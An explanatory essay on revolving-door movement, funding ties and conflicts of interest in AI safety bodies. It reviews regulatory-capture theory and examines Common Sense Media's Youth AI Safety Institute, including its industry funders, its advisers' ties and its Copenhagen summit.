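# The revolving door between regulators, technology companies and AI safety advisory boards

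## What the revolving door means for AI safety bodies

The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and the companies that the office regulates, as when a banking regulator takes a job at a bank or a banker goes to work for the regulator. The issue now arises in artificial intelligence because governments, companies and charities have set up organisations that test AI systems or advise on their risks. Former officials and former technology executives advise some of these AI safety bodies, and AI companies provide some of the funding. The concern is that such ties could influence the questions a body studies, the standards it sets and the remedies it recommends. In the extreme case, the result could be regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

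Transparency International UK, in *Managing Revolving Door Risks in Westminster* (2023), defines the term a little more widely to include moves into the voluntary sector, which matters because some AI safety bodies are charities. The group campaigns against corruption, but it does not want to end all movement between sectors. Its example of a useful exchange is Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, which brought government staff together with supply-chain specialists from private companies. Similarly, an AI institute that turned away everyone who had ever worked at an AI company would probably have trouble finding people who know how the systems work.

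Philip Hammond's case is typical. As Britain's finance minister, he met the founder of OakNorth, a bank for smaller businesses, and executives of SoftBank, a major investor in it. After leaving office, he asked for clearance to join OakNorth's advisory board. The committee that vets such jobs noted his part in making financial policy, but found no measure that had significantly affected OakNorth in particular and judged that the appointment was within the rules. OakNorth's co-founder said that Hammond's "connectivity with finance ministers and business leaders" abroad was highly valuable. Transparency International UK does not claim that Hammond did the bank a favour while in office. His is a revolving-door case because he had power over a sector and then took a post with a firm in it.

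Such moves are common in Britain. Transparency International UK counted 217 former ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers who sought advice on 604 outside roles between January 2017 and June 2022. Of those roles, 177 overlapped with the person's old brief. Few governments could produce a comparable figure, since only nine OECD countries collect data on how often these moves happen.

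A move can also fit the pattern closely without an inquiry finding fault. A European Commission staff member left for a global law firm in January 2022, with the Commission's permission and under restrictions, and later joined a company. A transparency group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. In *How the European Commission responded to concerns about a former staff member* (2025), the Ombudsman found no maladministration.

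### Ties that are not job moves

People also use "revolving door" to describe ties in which nobody changes jobs. This loose usage is a problem because these ties work differently and call for different remedies.

Rules about what former officials may do next do not cover company funding of a safety body, because no one changes jobs. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test the AI products that children use. The institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. The relevant safeguard is editorial independence, which Common Sense Media says the institute has, meaning that funders have no say over what it tests, finds or publishes.

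A former official may also publicly support an AI safety body without working for it, for example by hosting an event or providing a quotation for a press release. The official lends the body their reputation and perhaps some contacts. They may receive no pay and hold no post, in which case a register of jobs would not record their support.

Holding two positions at once is arguably more serious than moving from one to the other, because the two loyalties overlap. Bill Crothers, the British government's chief commercial officer, was for a couple of months also an employee of Greensill Capital, a finance company that later collapsed. A recent example in AI is Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, who became the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI. The choice drew criticism, as Haeck (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*.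 According to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026), the Commission responded that Snabe would suspend his part in several boards, including those of Google Cloud and C3.ai, until his term ends in March 2027.

A serving politician who speaks at a safety body's event has the weakest tie to it. The body gains attention and some authority by association, the politician gains a platform, and neither necessarily owes the other anything afterwards.

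### Four kinds of AI safety body

How much any of these ties matters depends on factors such as who appoints the safety body's members, who funds it, and whether anyone has to follow its advice.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the government institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024 as technical bodies with no regulatory powers. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023. The state hires its staff and pays for its work. In late 2024 its budget was about £100 million up to 2030, compared with $10 million for the American institute for 2024/2025. The British institute tests advanced models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it cannot order a company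 to hold a model back. The paper also reports a criticism that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

A statutory expert panel is created by law. For example, the EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission selects the members, and public money supports their work. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, and can alert it to a model that seems to pose a serious risk. The panel has no regulatory powers of its own, so an alert may lead the Commission to use its powers but does not compel it to.

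Companies also set up their own councils. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses several, including the one at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment. Axon's board of directors appointed the council's initial members. The company paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, or $15,000 a year for attending both official meetings. The council's advice did not bind Axon. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the council, and nine of its eleven members resigned.

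Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what content may stay on Facebook and Instagram, was the only such board that Schuett and colleagues found with the power to make binding decisions. But Meta both funds the trust that pays for the board and appoints the trustees.

The Youth AI Safety Institute is a nonprofit tester run by Common Sense Media, which also announced its first advisers. Donors, including AI companies, fund it. No company has to act on its results. Common Sense Media compares the method to crash-test ratings for cars, where a tester publishes scores and buyers put pressure on manufacturers. Such a tester depends on its reputation for independence, so even a tie that didn't change its findings could harm it.

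### Two meanings of "board"

The word "board" causes a lot of confusion in this field. A board of directors sets an organisation's strategy, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. An advisory board gives advice, which the directors can ignore.

Schuett and colleagues write that an advisory board usually cannot force a company's directors to do anything. Any influence it has comes from good relations with the people in charge or from the threat of public protest. Members can publish their views or resign publicly, as members of Axon's board did. A company can also sign a contract that makes an outside board's decisions binding, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them would be liability for breach of contract.

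The Youth AI Safety Institute has a Board of Advisors that offers guidance, while its parent organisation, Common Sense Media, keeps legal control. Vivek Murthy, a former US Surgeon General, sits on Common Sense Media's board of directors and is its liaison to the advisory board.

An advisory seat can still be valuable to whoever offers it. A quarter of the 604 roles in Transparency International UK's count had advisory titles, and the group suspects that such jobs can include advising on how to lobby the government the person has just left.

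### Conflicts of interest, and five ways to handle them

A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could sway someone's judgement in a role, or could reasonably appear to, whether or not it does. The OECD's guidelines for public servants (OECD 2003), the standard official treatment, distinguish actual, apparent and potential conflicts. Suppose that an official at a government institute owns shares in an AI company. The conflict is actual if the official is helping to evaluate that company's model, and potential if the official works on something unrelated but might later move to the evaluation team. It would be apparent if outsiders believed the shares could affect the official's work when they could not, perhaps because the official had sold them last year.

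Apparent conflicts of interest are a problem because outsiders, who can see a person's ties but not their finances or state of mind, generally cannot tell them from actual ones. This may be why *Identifying, managing and preventing conflict of interest* (Johnsøn, 2026), a presentation by an OECD official, uses the word "perceived" and defines it by what a reasonable observer could think.

Under the OECD's guidelines, private interests need not be financial and can include family, affiliations and talks about a future job. Having a conflict of interest is not in itself misconduct, because the term describes an adviser's situation rather than their actions. When a private interest has in fact corrupted a decision, the guidelines call it abuse of office or even corruption. The guidelines cover public officials, which many advisers to AI safety bodies are not, but the distinctions apply to them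 well enough.

Five tools for managing conflicts of interest come up repeatedly. Disclosure is a statement of relevant interests, either to the organisation or to the public. Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict. Divestment means giving up the interest, usually by selling it. A cooling-off period is a set time after leaving a post during which certain jobs or lobbying are banned or need approval. Former European commissioners, for instance, must give notice of new professional activities for two years, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ethics committee opinions on commissioners' intended new jobs should be made public*. Exclusion keeps people with a particular tie off a body altogether, as Common Sense Media does with current employees and affiliates of the institute's funders and partners.

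These tools suit different kinds of conflict. The OECD warns that declaring an interest does not by itself resolve a conflict and must be followed by further action. It recommends recusal for conflicts that come up rarely. An adviser with a large stake in a leading AI company would have to sit out much of every meeting, so divestment or exclusion makes more sense. Divestment does not remove conflicts that arise from old friendships or the hope of a future job.

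### Vestager and von der Leyen

Margrethe Vestager and Ursula von der Leyen are the two Europeans mentioned most often in discussions of the revolving door. Neither fits the classic pattern of a regulator who goes to work for a regulated company.

Vestager led several ministries in Denmark and was deputy prime minister before becoming the European commissioner for competition in 2014. She kept that post until 2024 and was also an executive vice-president of the Commission from 2019. Her department fined both Google and Apple, so a job with either would have been a clear example of the revolving door. Instead, the Technical University of Denmark (DTU, 2024) announced that she would chair its board from January 2025. It is a governing board, which approves the university's strategy and budget and appoints its president, according to DTU's *Chair of the Board*. Vestager also chairs an advisory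 board on the EU for the Danish think tank EUROPA, according to Bruegel's *Margrethe Vestager*.

Former European commissioners need the Commission's approval for new occupations, and the Commission publishes its decisions in *Commission Decisions on post-mandate occupations*. As of June 2026, it had three entries for Vestager since her last months in office: DTU, a fellowship at Oxford and the Augusta Victoria Hospital. None is a technology company. Thierry Breton, the former commissioner for the internal market, received approval in January 2025 for a role with Bank of America.

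Vestager has publicly backed the Youth AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 she co-hosted the Copenhagen summit where the institute made its European debut, and in Common Sense Media's *Leaders Gather for Inaugural Copenhagen Youth AI Summit* (2026) she called it "a key part of the global AI safety ecosystem". That announcement names five of the institute's advisers, but she is not one of them. In September she was also one of the people behind a proposed AI strategy for Europe, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*. Her two-year notice period expired at the end of November 2026, so the register will be less useful for tracking what she does next.

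Von der Leyen is still in office. She ran three German federal ministries before becoming President of the Commission in 2019, and will hold the post until 2029, according to the European Commission's *About the President*. Her connection with the institute is a speech at its Copenhagen summit, where she said the EU could propose limits on children's access to social media as soon as that summer, as The Brussels Times reported in *Von der Leyen signals sweeping restrictions to shield children from online harms*. She is not on the institute's published list of advisers. Some observers may see an apparent conflict in a Commission president sharing a platform with an organisation that takes money from companies the Commission regulates, but an actual conflict would require a private interest of her own, which giving a speech does not create.

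## How a job move or a board seat could change an agenda

Most theories of how industries influence their regulators go back to the economist Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways.

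Stigler's article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although the phrase does not appear in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The article also has a reputation for overclaiming, which a ProMarket essay fifty years after its publication puts first among its weaknesses.

Stigler wrote little about officials' later jobs, but he suspected that leading legislators receive much of their reward outside politics. That would explain why so many are lawyers, because a company can send business to a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe one who was a physician. A well-paid job after public office could work the same way. Brezis and Weiss (1997) call such a job an implicit bribe.

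The favour an official can offer in return is often silence. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the field using a three-level model, typically made up of a government, the agency that works for it and the company the agency oversees. The agency learns things about the company that the government cannot see, so it can help the company by keeping quiet. An AI safety body is in a similar position because it knows what its tests found and what it decided not to test. Outsiders are even less likely to notice the tests it left out.

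### A future job as a reward for leniency

Suppose an official at a government institute tests a company's model and finds a problem. The company would prefer a mild report. It cannot legally pay for one, but it can hire the official two years later. An official who expects to be hired may describe the problem as minor, or leave that kind of problem out of next year's test plan.

Once the official has written the mild report, nothing obliges the company to hire them. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2021) explains how an implicit promise of a job can still be credible. In its model, a company repeatedly seeks approval for a product, and each time a new expert checks whether the product is dangerous. An expert who finds evidence of danger can sometimes hide it. Since hiring is public, later experts can see whether the company rewarded earlier ones who kept quiet.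 A company that expects to need many more approvals therefore has a reason to keep its word. Secret bribes cannot build this reputation, because later experts don't see them. The company and the expert also don't need an explicit deal, so ordinary anti-corruption measures may not detect the arrangement.

If a company needs approval only once, or cares little about the future, its promise of a later job for the regulator isn't credible, and it's safe to let regulators move to industry. An institute that tests each major model from the same few companies looks more like a regulator whose approval a company needs repeatedly.

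If officials go easier on a future employer than on other companies, especially after that employer has hired one of their colleagues, that would be evidence for this mechanism. Equally tough treatment would be evidence against it. A lenient record alone shows little, since the products may have been safe.

The reward could also grow with the company. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, treats the future job as a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. The official would give up public pay worth *K* for a share *α* of the company's value *V*, and would move only if *αV* exceeded *K*, so the option pays *αV* − *K* or zero, whichever is greater. In the paper's illustration, *V* is 1, *α* is 5% and *K* is 0.03, so the option pays 0.02. If favourable regulation raises the company's value by 16%, the payoff rises by 40%,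 to 0.028. Because the official can stay put if the company does badly, bigger swings in its value also make the option more valuable, so the official might tolerate risks that the public would not want. In the illustration, the company's debts rise from 55% to about 62% of its value as that value grows.

These numbers are illustrative, and the paper has no data of its own. It draws on other studies, including Dal Bó's review, which reports that American telecoms commissioners who later took industry jobs supported industry nearly 11 percent more in their last year in office. The model assumes that the official's signals raise the company's value, and it leaves out the possibility that employers prefer a tougher official. It explains why an official who expects shares might go easy on a company, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

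### The same hope can make an official strict

Employers may value an official's skill more than favorable treatment. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argued that the prospect of an industry job can lead officials to learn more about the industry, which also makes them better regulators, and to regulate more aggressively to show the industry what they can do. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang offer a similar explanation for the stricter enforcement they found among American regulators who went through the revolving door.

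In a hypothetical case, an official earns £80,000 and might get an outside job next year that pays £200,000. That prospect could make them more lenient if companies hire people who have been easy to deal with, or stricter if employers such as law firms and companies' own safety teams want people who are good at finding faults.

| Job market | Official's choice | Chance of outside job | Expected pay next year |
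|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards leniency | Lenient | 50% | £140,000 |
| Rewards leniency | Strict | 10% | £92,000 |
| Rewards skill | Lenient | 10% | £92,000 |
| Rewards skill | Strict | 50% | £140,000 |

Expected pay is *w* + *p*(*W* − *w*), where *w* is the public salary, *W* is the outside salary and *p* is the chance of getting the outside job. This year's salary is left out because, as Brezis and Weiss note, the official receives it whatever they decide. As long as the outside job pays more, an official who cares only about money will choose whatever raises *p*. Leniency raises it in the first market and strictness does in the second, so theory alone cannot settle whether the revolving door makes officials more lenient or more strict.

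A bigger pay gap strengthens the incentive but doesn't change its direction. In the first market, leniency is worth £48,000 a year, so an official who valued doing the job properly at more than that would still be strict. If the outside job paid £680,000, leniency would be worth £240,000, and fewer officials would stay strict.

To tell the two markets apart, a researcher would need to know whom employers choose. Evidence that employers hire the toughest officials, and that officials who hope to leave become more thorough, would support Che's account. Evidence that the toughest officials have trouble finding work would count against it.

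Che also argued that a government may do better by tolerating some collusion. An official has to discover a problem before they can sell their silence about it, so the hope of a deal gives them a reason to look harder. Some deals fall through, and the government then learns about the problem. Suppose an honest but unmotivated official would find and report 20 of a product's 100 flaws. An official hoping for deals finds 60, and half the deals fail, so the government hears about 30. If fewer than a third of the deals failed, the government would hear about fewer than 20 flaws and be worse off.

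A complete ban on outside jobs would remove both the temptation to be lenient and the incentive to be strict. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a conditional ban, which applies only to experts who report no evidence of danger. In the first job market above, it would cut the lenient official's chance of an outside job to zero and leave the strict official's at 10%. The strict official would then earn £92,000 on average, and the lenient official £80,000.

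Such a ban would be harder to apply to AI testing. De Chiara and Schwarz assume that experts can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Safety test results are often open to interpretation, so an official might exaggerate a small problem to stay eligible for a job at the company. De Chiara and Schwarz also warn that if a company can affect how safe its product is, the ban gives it a reason to invest too little in safety, since it can hire the expert only when the expert finds something wrong.

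### What policy experts said in 2024

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked specialists how companies influence AI policy in the United States. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans from government, research organisations and civil society, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

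Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Influence over academics, for instance through research funding, came up in ten, and companies withholding information or releasing it selectively came up in nine. Seven interviews covered the status of company executives and engineers, and another seven covered influence over the media.

Some interviewees described the revolving door as pervasive in Congress, where AI companies had hired lobbying firms that employed former congressional staff, while others did not yet see it as a major issue. One interviewee expected it to approach the scale seen in the defence sector once a company's fortunes could depend on how an agency interpreted a single line of law.

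Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Most worried mainly about rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, whereas Stigler expected industries to use regulation to keep out competitors.

The study cannot measure how much any channel changed policy. It counts the interviews in which interviewees treated a channel as important after the interviewer had raised it. The sample was not random, and the study has no comparison with policy that companies did not try to influence. It was also done before any government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

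Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news articles about major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. This study has a similar limit to earlier work, because news articles can document attempts at influence but rarely show what would have happened without them.

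### Former colleagues and shared assumptions

A tie can affect an agenda even when everyone involved is sincere and nobody hopes for a reward. Someone who has spent years at an AI company will have absorbed its views about which risks are serious and which tests are rigorous. If they join a safety body's staff or board, they bring those views with them and may still call their old colleagues for advice. The body then studies the problems that people in the industry find important. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, likewise says that capture often arises from ordinary contact between regulators and companies.

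One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that heavy attention to text and image generation lets uses in policing, surveillance and the military go ignored. Another said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more data than their critics. This complicates the argument that officials may be strict to impress future employers, since such an official might run very demanding technical tests and still neglect questions about, say, jobs or policing.

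A board member with industry ties and industry views may have held those views before the ties began. One interviewee noted that a company can support people who already agree with it, and others mentioned advisory board seats as one way to do so. The best evidence would be what the person said before the tie began. If their views later moved towards the company's, that would suggest influence, and if they stayed the same, the better explanation would be that the company selected someone who already agreed with it.

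For a whole body, the relevant evidence would be a test plan that changes when its membership changes but its legal remit does not. If bodies with and without industry veterans chose much the same questions, shared assumptions would probably not matter much. No one interviewed in 2024 suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, as some financial regulators had with banks.

### Dependence on companies for access

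A government institute without regulatory powers generally needs a company's agreement to test an unreleased model. If the institute could lose access to the next model over a harsh report, its staff have a reason to soften the wording or choose less awkward topics, even if the company never threatens them.

Companies have information to withhold. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and one worried that developers could slow official inquiries. Ball adds that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know much more than they do.

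Depending on companies for access could influence a body even if its staff had no industry ties, so cooling-off periods would not prevent this. A former insider might even help, because they would know which documents to ask for. Companies may also depend on the body, since they may need an outside test to reassure customers or the government. It would be evidence of this influence if companies restricted access after critical reports and the next reports were gentler, and evidence against it if a body regularly published damaging findings and kept its access.

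### What a well-known name adds

Politicians and journalists usually cannot judge the quality of a safety test, so they may rely on the reputation of the people behind it. A former minister or famous engineer on the advisory board can get a report read, even if they had no influence on it. The problems the report covers may then move up the public agenda ahead of others that are just as serious.

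One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO" and may come to mirror his views. Another said that companies dismiss outside experts as out of date and present their own engineers as the people who really understand AI.

This is probably the easiest mechanism to test. A researcher could show two groups of officials the same report, with the famous adviser's name on only one group's copies. If both groups found it equally persuasive, the name would add little.

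### The case for keeping the door open

Expertise in advanced AI is scarce outside the companies that build it, and officials who lack it can be lenient by accident. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said technology companies had broken existing rules for as long as ten years because enforcers lacked understanding and capacity, and gave the example of racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. An official who has built advanced AI systems is more likely to notice when a company leaves something out.

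The prospect of a later job also helps governments recruit. De Chiara and Schwarz note that people may accept lower public pay because they expect to earn more afterwards. In the example above, an official who manages their job prospects well expects £140,000 next year. If the government barred officials from taking such jobs, it would have to raise the £80,000 salary by £60,000 to make the post equally attractive. Ball suggests that fixed pay scales and slow hiring already make it hard for governments to attract experts, although by most accounts the British and American institutes had recruited well by early 2025.

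Moves from government to industry have benefits too, since former officials can help companies understand what regulators want and why. In *Behind the Revolving Door*, Salant (1995) argues that a company's managers have little incentive to invest when they and their regulators all serve short terms that end together. Staggered terms and the prospect of later industry jobs can give both sides a reason to honour past cooperation, which can improve the company's performance. Salant was writing about public utilities, and an AI company racing its competitors may already have enough incentive to invest, except perhaps in safety.

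Some critics of regulation think the danger of capture is serious enough that governments should not create a central AI regulator. Ball argues that such a regulator would know less than the companies and would attract pressure from everyone whose work AI threatens, including doctors, lawyers and teachers. He proposes that the government license competing private bodies, which AI companies could choose to join in return for some protection from lawsuits. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rely mainly on general law, such as fraud and negligence law.

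The best reply is that capture is a matter of degree. Moss and Carpenter say that there is no longer compelling evidence for the older, more extreme diagnoses, and that preventing capture deserves as much study as capture itself. The danger of capture is then a reason to compare designs for a regulator, including private bodies. Companies that could choose their own certifier might pick a lenient one. Ball proposes safeguards against this and acknowledges that almost any regulation carries political risks.

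Even Stigler allowed that regulation could be better designed. He thought it pointless to preach to the commissioners who regulated American railways and trucks. He wrote that reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than serving the industry.

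## The Youth AI Safety Institute and its ties

The Youth AI Safety Institute has nearly all of these ties. Former officials and a former technology executive advise it, AI companies help fund it, and well-known politicians appeared at its European debut. It has also published ratings of its funders' products, so outsiders can start to check whether the ties make a difference.

Common Sense Media launched the institute on 5 May 2026, and CNN reported a starting budget of $20 million a year. *What we've learned from three years of testing AI* (Dixon, 2026) dates Common Sense's AI ratings to 2023, well before it announced any company funding for the institute. The institute is more ambitious than that earlier work. Dixon, an analyst there, writes that every AI company currently sets its own safety standard, and that the institute wants to set one for the whole industry.

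Before the institute's European debut, Common Sense Media said that the institute's standards and tests would help regulators turn laws such as the EU's AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act into practical protections. That role would give the institute more influence than a guide for parents has. If regulators borrowed its standards, anyone who had influenced the institute would also have influenced the rules.

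### Who pays for it

Common Sense Media classes Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as "industry-related" donors to the institute and the rest as "philanthropic". The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but it belongs in the industry-related group because it controls OpenAI. CalMatters, a Californian news site, reported that OpenAI agreed to place roughly a quarter of its assets in a nonprofit when it restructured, so the foundation also has a financial interest in how the company does.

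The philanthropic group also has some ties to the industry. In May it included Lee Ainslie of the hedge fund Maverick Capital, Jim Coulter of the private equity firm TPG and John H. N. Fisher of the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson. Investors like these may well have stakes in companies whose products the institute tests.

By December 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute had added the Bezos Family Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation to the philanthropic donors listed on its *We're crash-testing AI* page. The page no longer named Fisher and now listed a Caldwell Fisher Family Foundation. The three industry funders were unchanged.

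Common Sense Media did not say at the launch how much each donor gives, so it is hard to judge how much the institute depends on the industry. The institute could carry on without its three industry funders if they provided $2 million of the $20 million, but if they provided $14 million and left after a year of harsh ratings, most of its staff could be out of work.

Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, wished the institute luck but was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". He was responding to Geoffrey Fowler, a former *Washington Post* technology columnist and the institute's new head of public engagement. Fowler had written that the funders "get no say over what we publish", and that he had not let Jeff Bezos's ownership of the *Post* affect his criticism of Amazon.

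In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, Hendrix (2026) asked Bruce Reed, the head of AI at Common Sense Media, about conflicts of interest, and Reed gave a similar answer. He also pointed to Common Sense's 20 years of rating films, television and technology, and said that companies yell at it all the time.

These answers address the possibility that a funder could block or rewrite a report. Even without that power, a funder can have influence because it can decline to give again. Fowler's record at the *Post* is some evidence about Fowler, but weaker evidence of how an organisation acts when it plans next year's budget.

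Hendrix said that government institutes do not typically rely so much on corporate money. Reed replied that it would be great if government did this work, but that the current administration is not inclined to do it and that technology companies' money also has considerable influence in politics. This is a reasonable argument for having the institute, but a weaker one for taking money from AI companies, since the institute also has donors from outside the industry.

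The institute's favourite comparison, with car crash tests, is not much help on this point. Car insurers fund the best-known private crash tester in the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and they pay out less when cars are safer, whereas AI companies are in the position of the carmakers.

Hajdari's Euronews article, *Margrethe Vestager backs new AI Safety Institute for children*, raised a different doubt about the comparison. AI products update continuously and behave differently in different contexts, and the institute had not yet explained what a crash test for a chatbot would look like. Reed accepted that testing is a big technical challenge, but told Hendrix that agreeing on the standards is much harder. If he is right, the ties may matter more for the standards than for the tests, because someone has to decide how often a chatbot should give out a crisis hotline,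 while anyone can count how often it does.

### Reed and Siegel

Reed has moved between government and a nonprofit, whereas the classic revolving door runs between a regulator and a company. According to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025), he advised the group on technology policy from 2015 to 2020 and was a lead negotiator on California's 2018 consumer privacy law. He then became deputy chief of staff in Joe Biden's White House, where he led the work on Biden's executive order on AI and on the leading technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. He returned to Common Sense in March 2025, and Hendrix introduced him in May 2026 as the person who would lead the institute.

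As an official, Reed negotiated with the companies whose products his organisation now rates. He told Hendrix that Common Sense deals directly with "the top people at these companies". Such contacts are useful to a tester with no legal powers, which needs someone at the company to respond when a product fails. They could also make voluntary promises seem like the natural remedy, since Reed obtained such promises in government. He hopes that companies will fix the harms the institute finds, but he also wants state laws and has praised several.

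Tom Siegel fits the usual picture of a technology insider better. He became the institute's first executive director in September 2026, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media* (2026). Siegel worked at Google from 2004 to 2019 and founded its trust and safety team. He then co-founded TrustLab, which makes software for spotting safety threats online, and stepped aside as its chief executive the same month he joined the institute. If Siegel kept shares in TrustLab, as founders often do, and AI companies buy its tools, the institute's standards could affect the value of those shares.

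Siegel wants to develop the standards alongside AI companies, and the institute's effectiveness will depend partly on whether they cooperate. Government institutes also depend on companies for access. So far, this dependence has not stopped Siegel from criticizing AI companies. In the week he started, he called for a slowdown in AI development and said that Anthropic and OpenAI could do more to keep underage children off their chatbots. He also said that Google, his former employer, could easily let people turn off the AI answers in its search engine.

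### Who passes the conflict-of-interest policy

When Common Sense Media launched the institute, it announced a conflict-of-interest policy that bars "current employees or affiliates of funders or partner organizations" from the Board of Advisors. The table shows whether the six advisers and three other people connected with the institute fit that description, based on the posts that the institute and Common Sense Media list for them.

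| Person | Role | Main posts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivek Murthy | Chair of the advisers | Former US Surgeon General | Passes |
| Nadine Burke Harris | Adviser | Paediatrician; former Surgeon General of California | Passes |
| John Giannandrea | Adviser | Former head of AI strategy at Apple; former head of search and AI at Google | Passes |
| John King Jr. | Adviser | Chancellor of the State University of New York; former US Secretary of Education | Passes |
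| Jenny Radesky | Adviser | Professor of paediatrics, University of Michigan | Passes |
| Mehran Sahami | Adviser | Chair of computer science, Stanford | Passes unless all of Stanford counts as a partner |
| Bruce Reed | Staff | Former White House deputy chief of staff | Not covered |
| Tom Siegel | Staff | Former Google vice-president; co-founder of TrustLab | Not covered |
| Margrethe Vestager | Co-host of a summit | Former EU competition commissioner | Not covered |

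Sahami is the only borderline case. One of the institute's partners is the Brainstorm Lab at Stanford's medical school, and he works in Stanford's engineering school. He is a current employee of the partner if that means the university, but has no formal connection with it if that means the lab. The lab seems the more natural reading, but the word "affiliates" is vague enough to allow the other. He also holds a department chair named after Tencent, a Chinese technology company that makes AI models. The policy does not cover that tie because Tencent is not on the list of funders.

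Giannandrea easily meets the policy's terms, and his case shows how narrow the exclusion is. It covers people who work for funders and partners, but not people who work for other companies whose products the institute tests. As announced, the policy would exclude a Pinterest employee, but because Google is not on the list of funders, it would let a current Google employee advise the institute while it rates Google's products. Common Sense might never appoint a Google employee, however.

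Giannandrea has left both Apple and Google, so even a policy that covered every AI company would not exclude him unless it had a look-back period that covered his past jobs. Common Sense's announcement includes none. It also leaves out shareholdings, although large technology companies usually pay senior executives partly in shares. An adviser with a large holding in Google might not want the institute to call Google's search engine dangerous.

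The announcement doesn't mention later jobs either. An adviser could leave the institute and join OpenAI the next day, so advisers could still hope for a reward. The announcement also doesn't cover when an adviser should sit out a discussion.

A bigger gap may be that the exclusion, the only rule announced, applies only to the advisers. Robbie Torney, who leads the institute's standards and evaluations, probably has far more effect on a rating than an adviser who attends a few meetings a year. Staff may well have to follow other Common Sense Media rules.

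Advisers can also criticize products publicly. In August 2026, Radesky and Torney published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, a critique of a new OpenAI product that the institute had not yet tested.

In May, Murthy was a director of Common Sense Media and its liaison to the advisory board. By December he had become the advisory board's chair, the most notable change to that board. If he is still a director, he helps control the parent organisation while leading the group that gives its institute outside advice.

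The institute's home page has a statement of independence, which discloses that some funders make products the institute tests, but it does not set out the conflict-of-interest policy. The wording from earlier in the year was much the same. A quotation from an executive of the OpenAI Foundation about the importance of independent evaluation appears directly below the current statement.

### The Copenhagen summit

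Vestager co-hosted the summit with Common Sense Media and Save the Children Denmark in the Danish Parliament on 12 May 2026. The speakers Common Sense Media announced included Ursula von der Leyen; Melanie Dawes, head of the British communications regulator Ofcom; and Bill Ready, chief executive of Pinterest.

The Commission and Ofcom both regulate Pinterest, which helps fund the institute. All three spoke at the summit that introduced the institute, which hopes to supply regulators with standards. Companies pay lobbyists a good deal for this kind of introduction. However, speaking at the same summit is not evidence of a private conversation, and officials who regulate technology companies have to meet them.

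Vestager holds no post at the institute, so no policy on advisers could apply to her. Hajdari placed her among the most prominent figures "lending political weight to the initiative", and that weight comes largely from the decade she spent regulating technology companies. Someone who knows she fined Google may assume that a body she supports is tough on the industry.

Von der Leyen gave the institute less support than Reed suggested. Just after describing plans for the institute, he told Hendrix that "the leader of the European Union came to endorse this idea". But the published text of her speech, *Keynote address by President von der Leyen at the European Summit*, never mentions the institute or independent ratings of AI products. She spoke mostly about social media, including the Commission's cases against TikTok, Meta and X, and a free app for checking users' ages. She made a comparison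 with cars, but used it to argue that manufacturers must make their products safe. Reed may have meant only that she supported protecting children from AI, but a listener could wrongly conclude that she had endorsed the institute.

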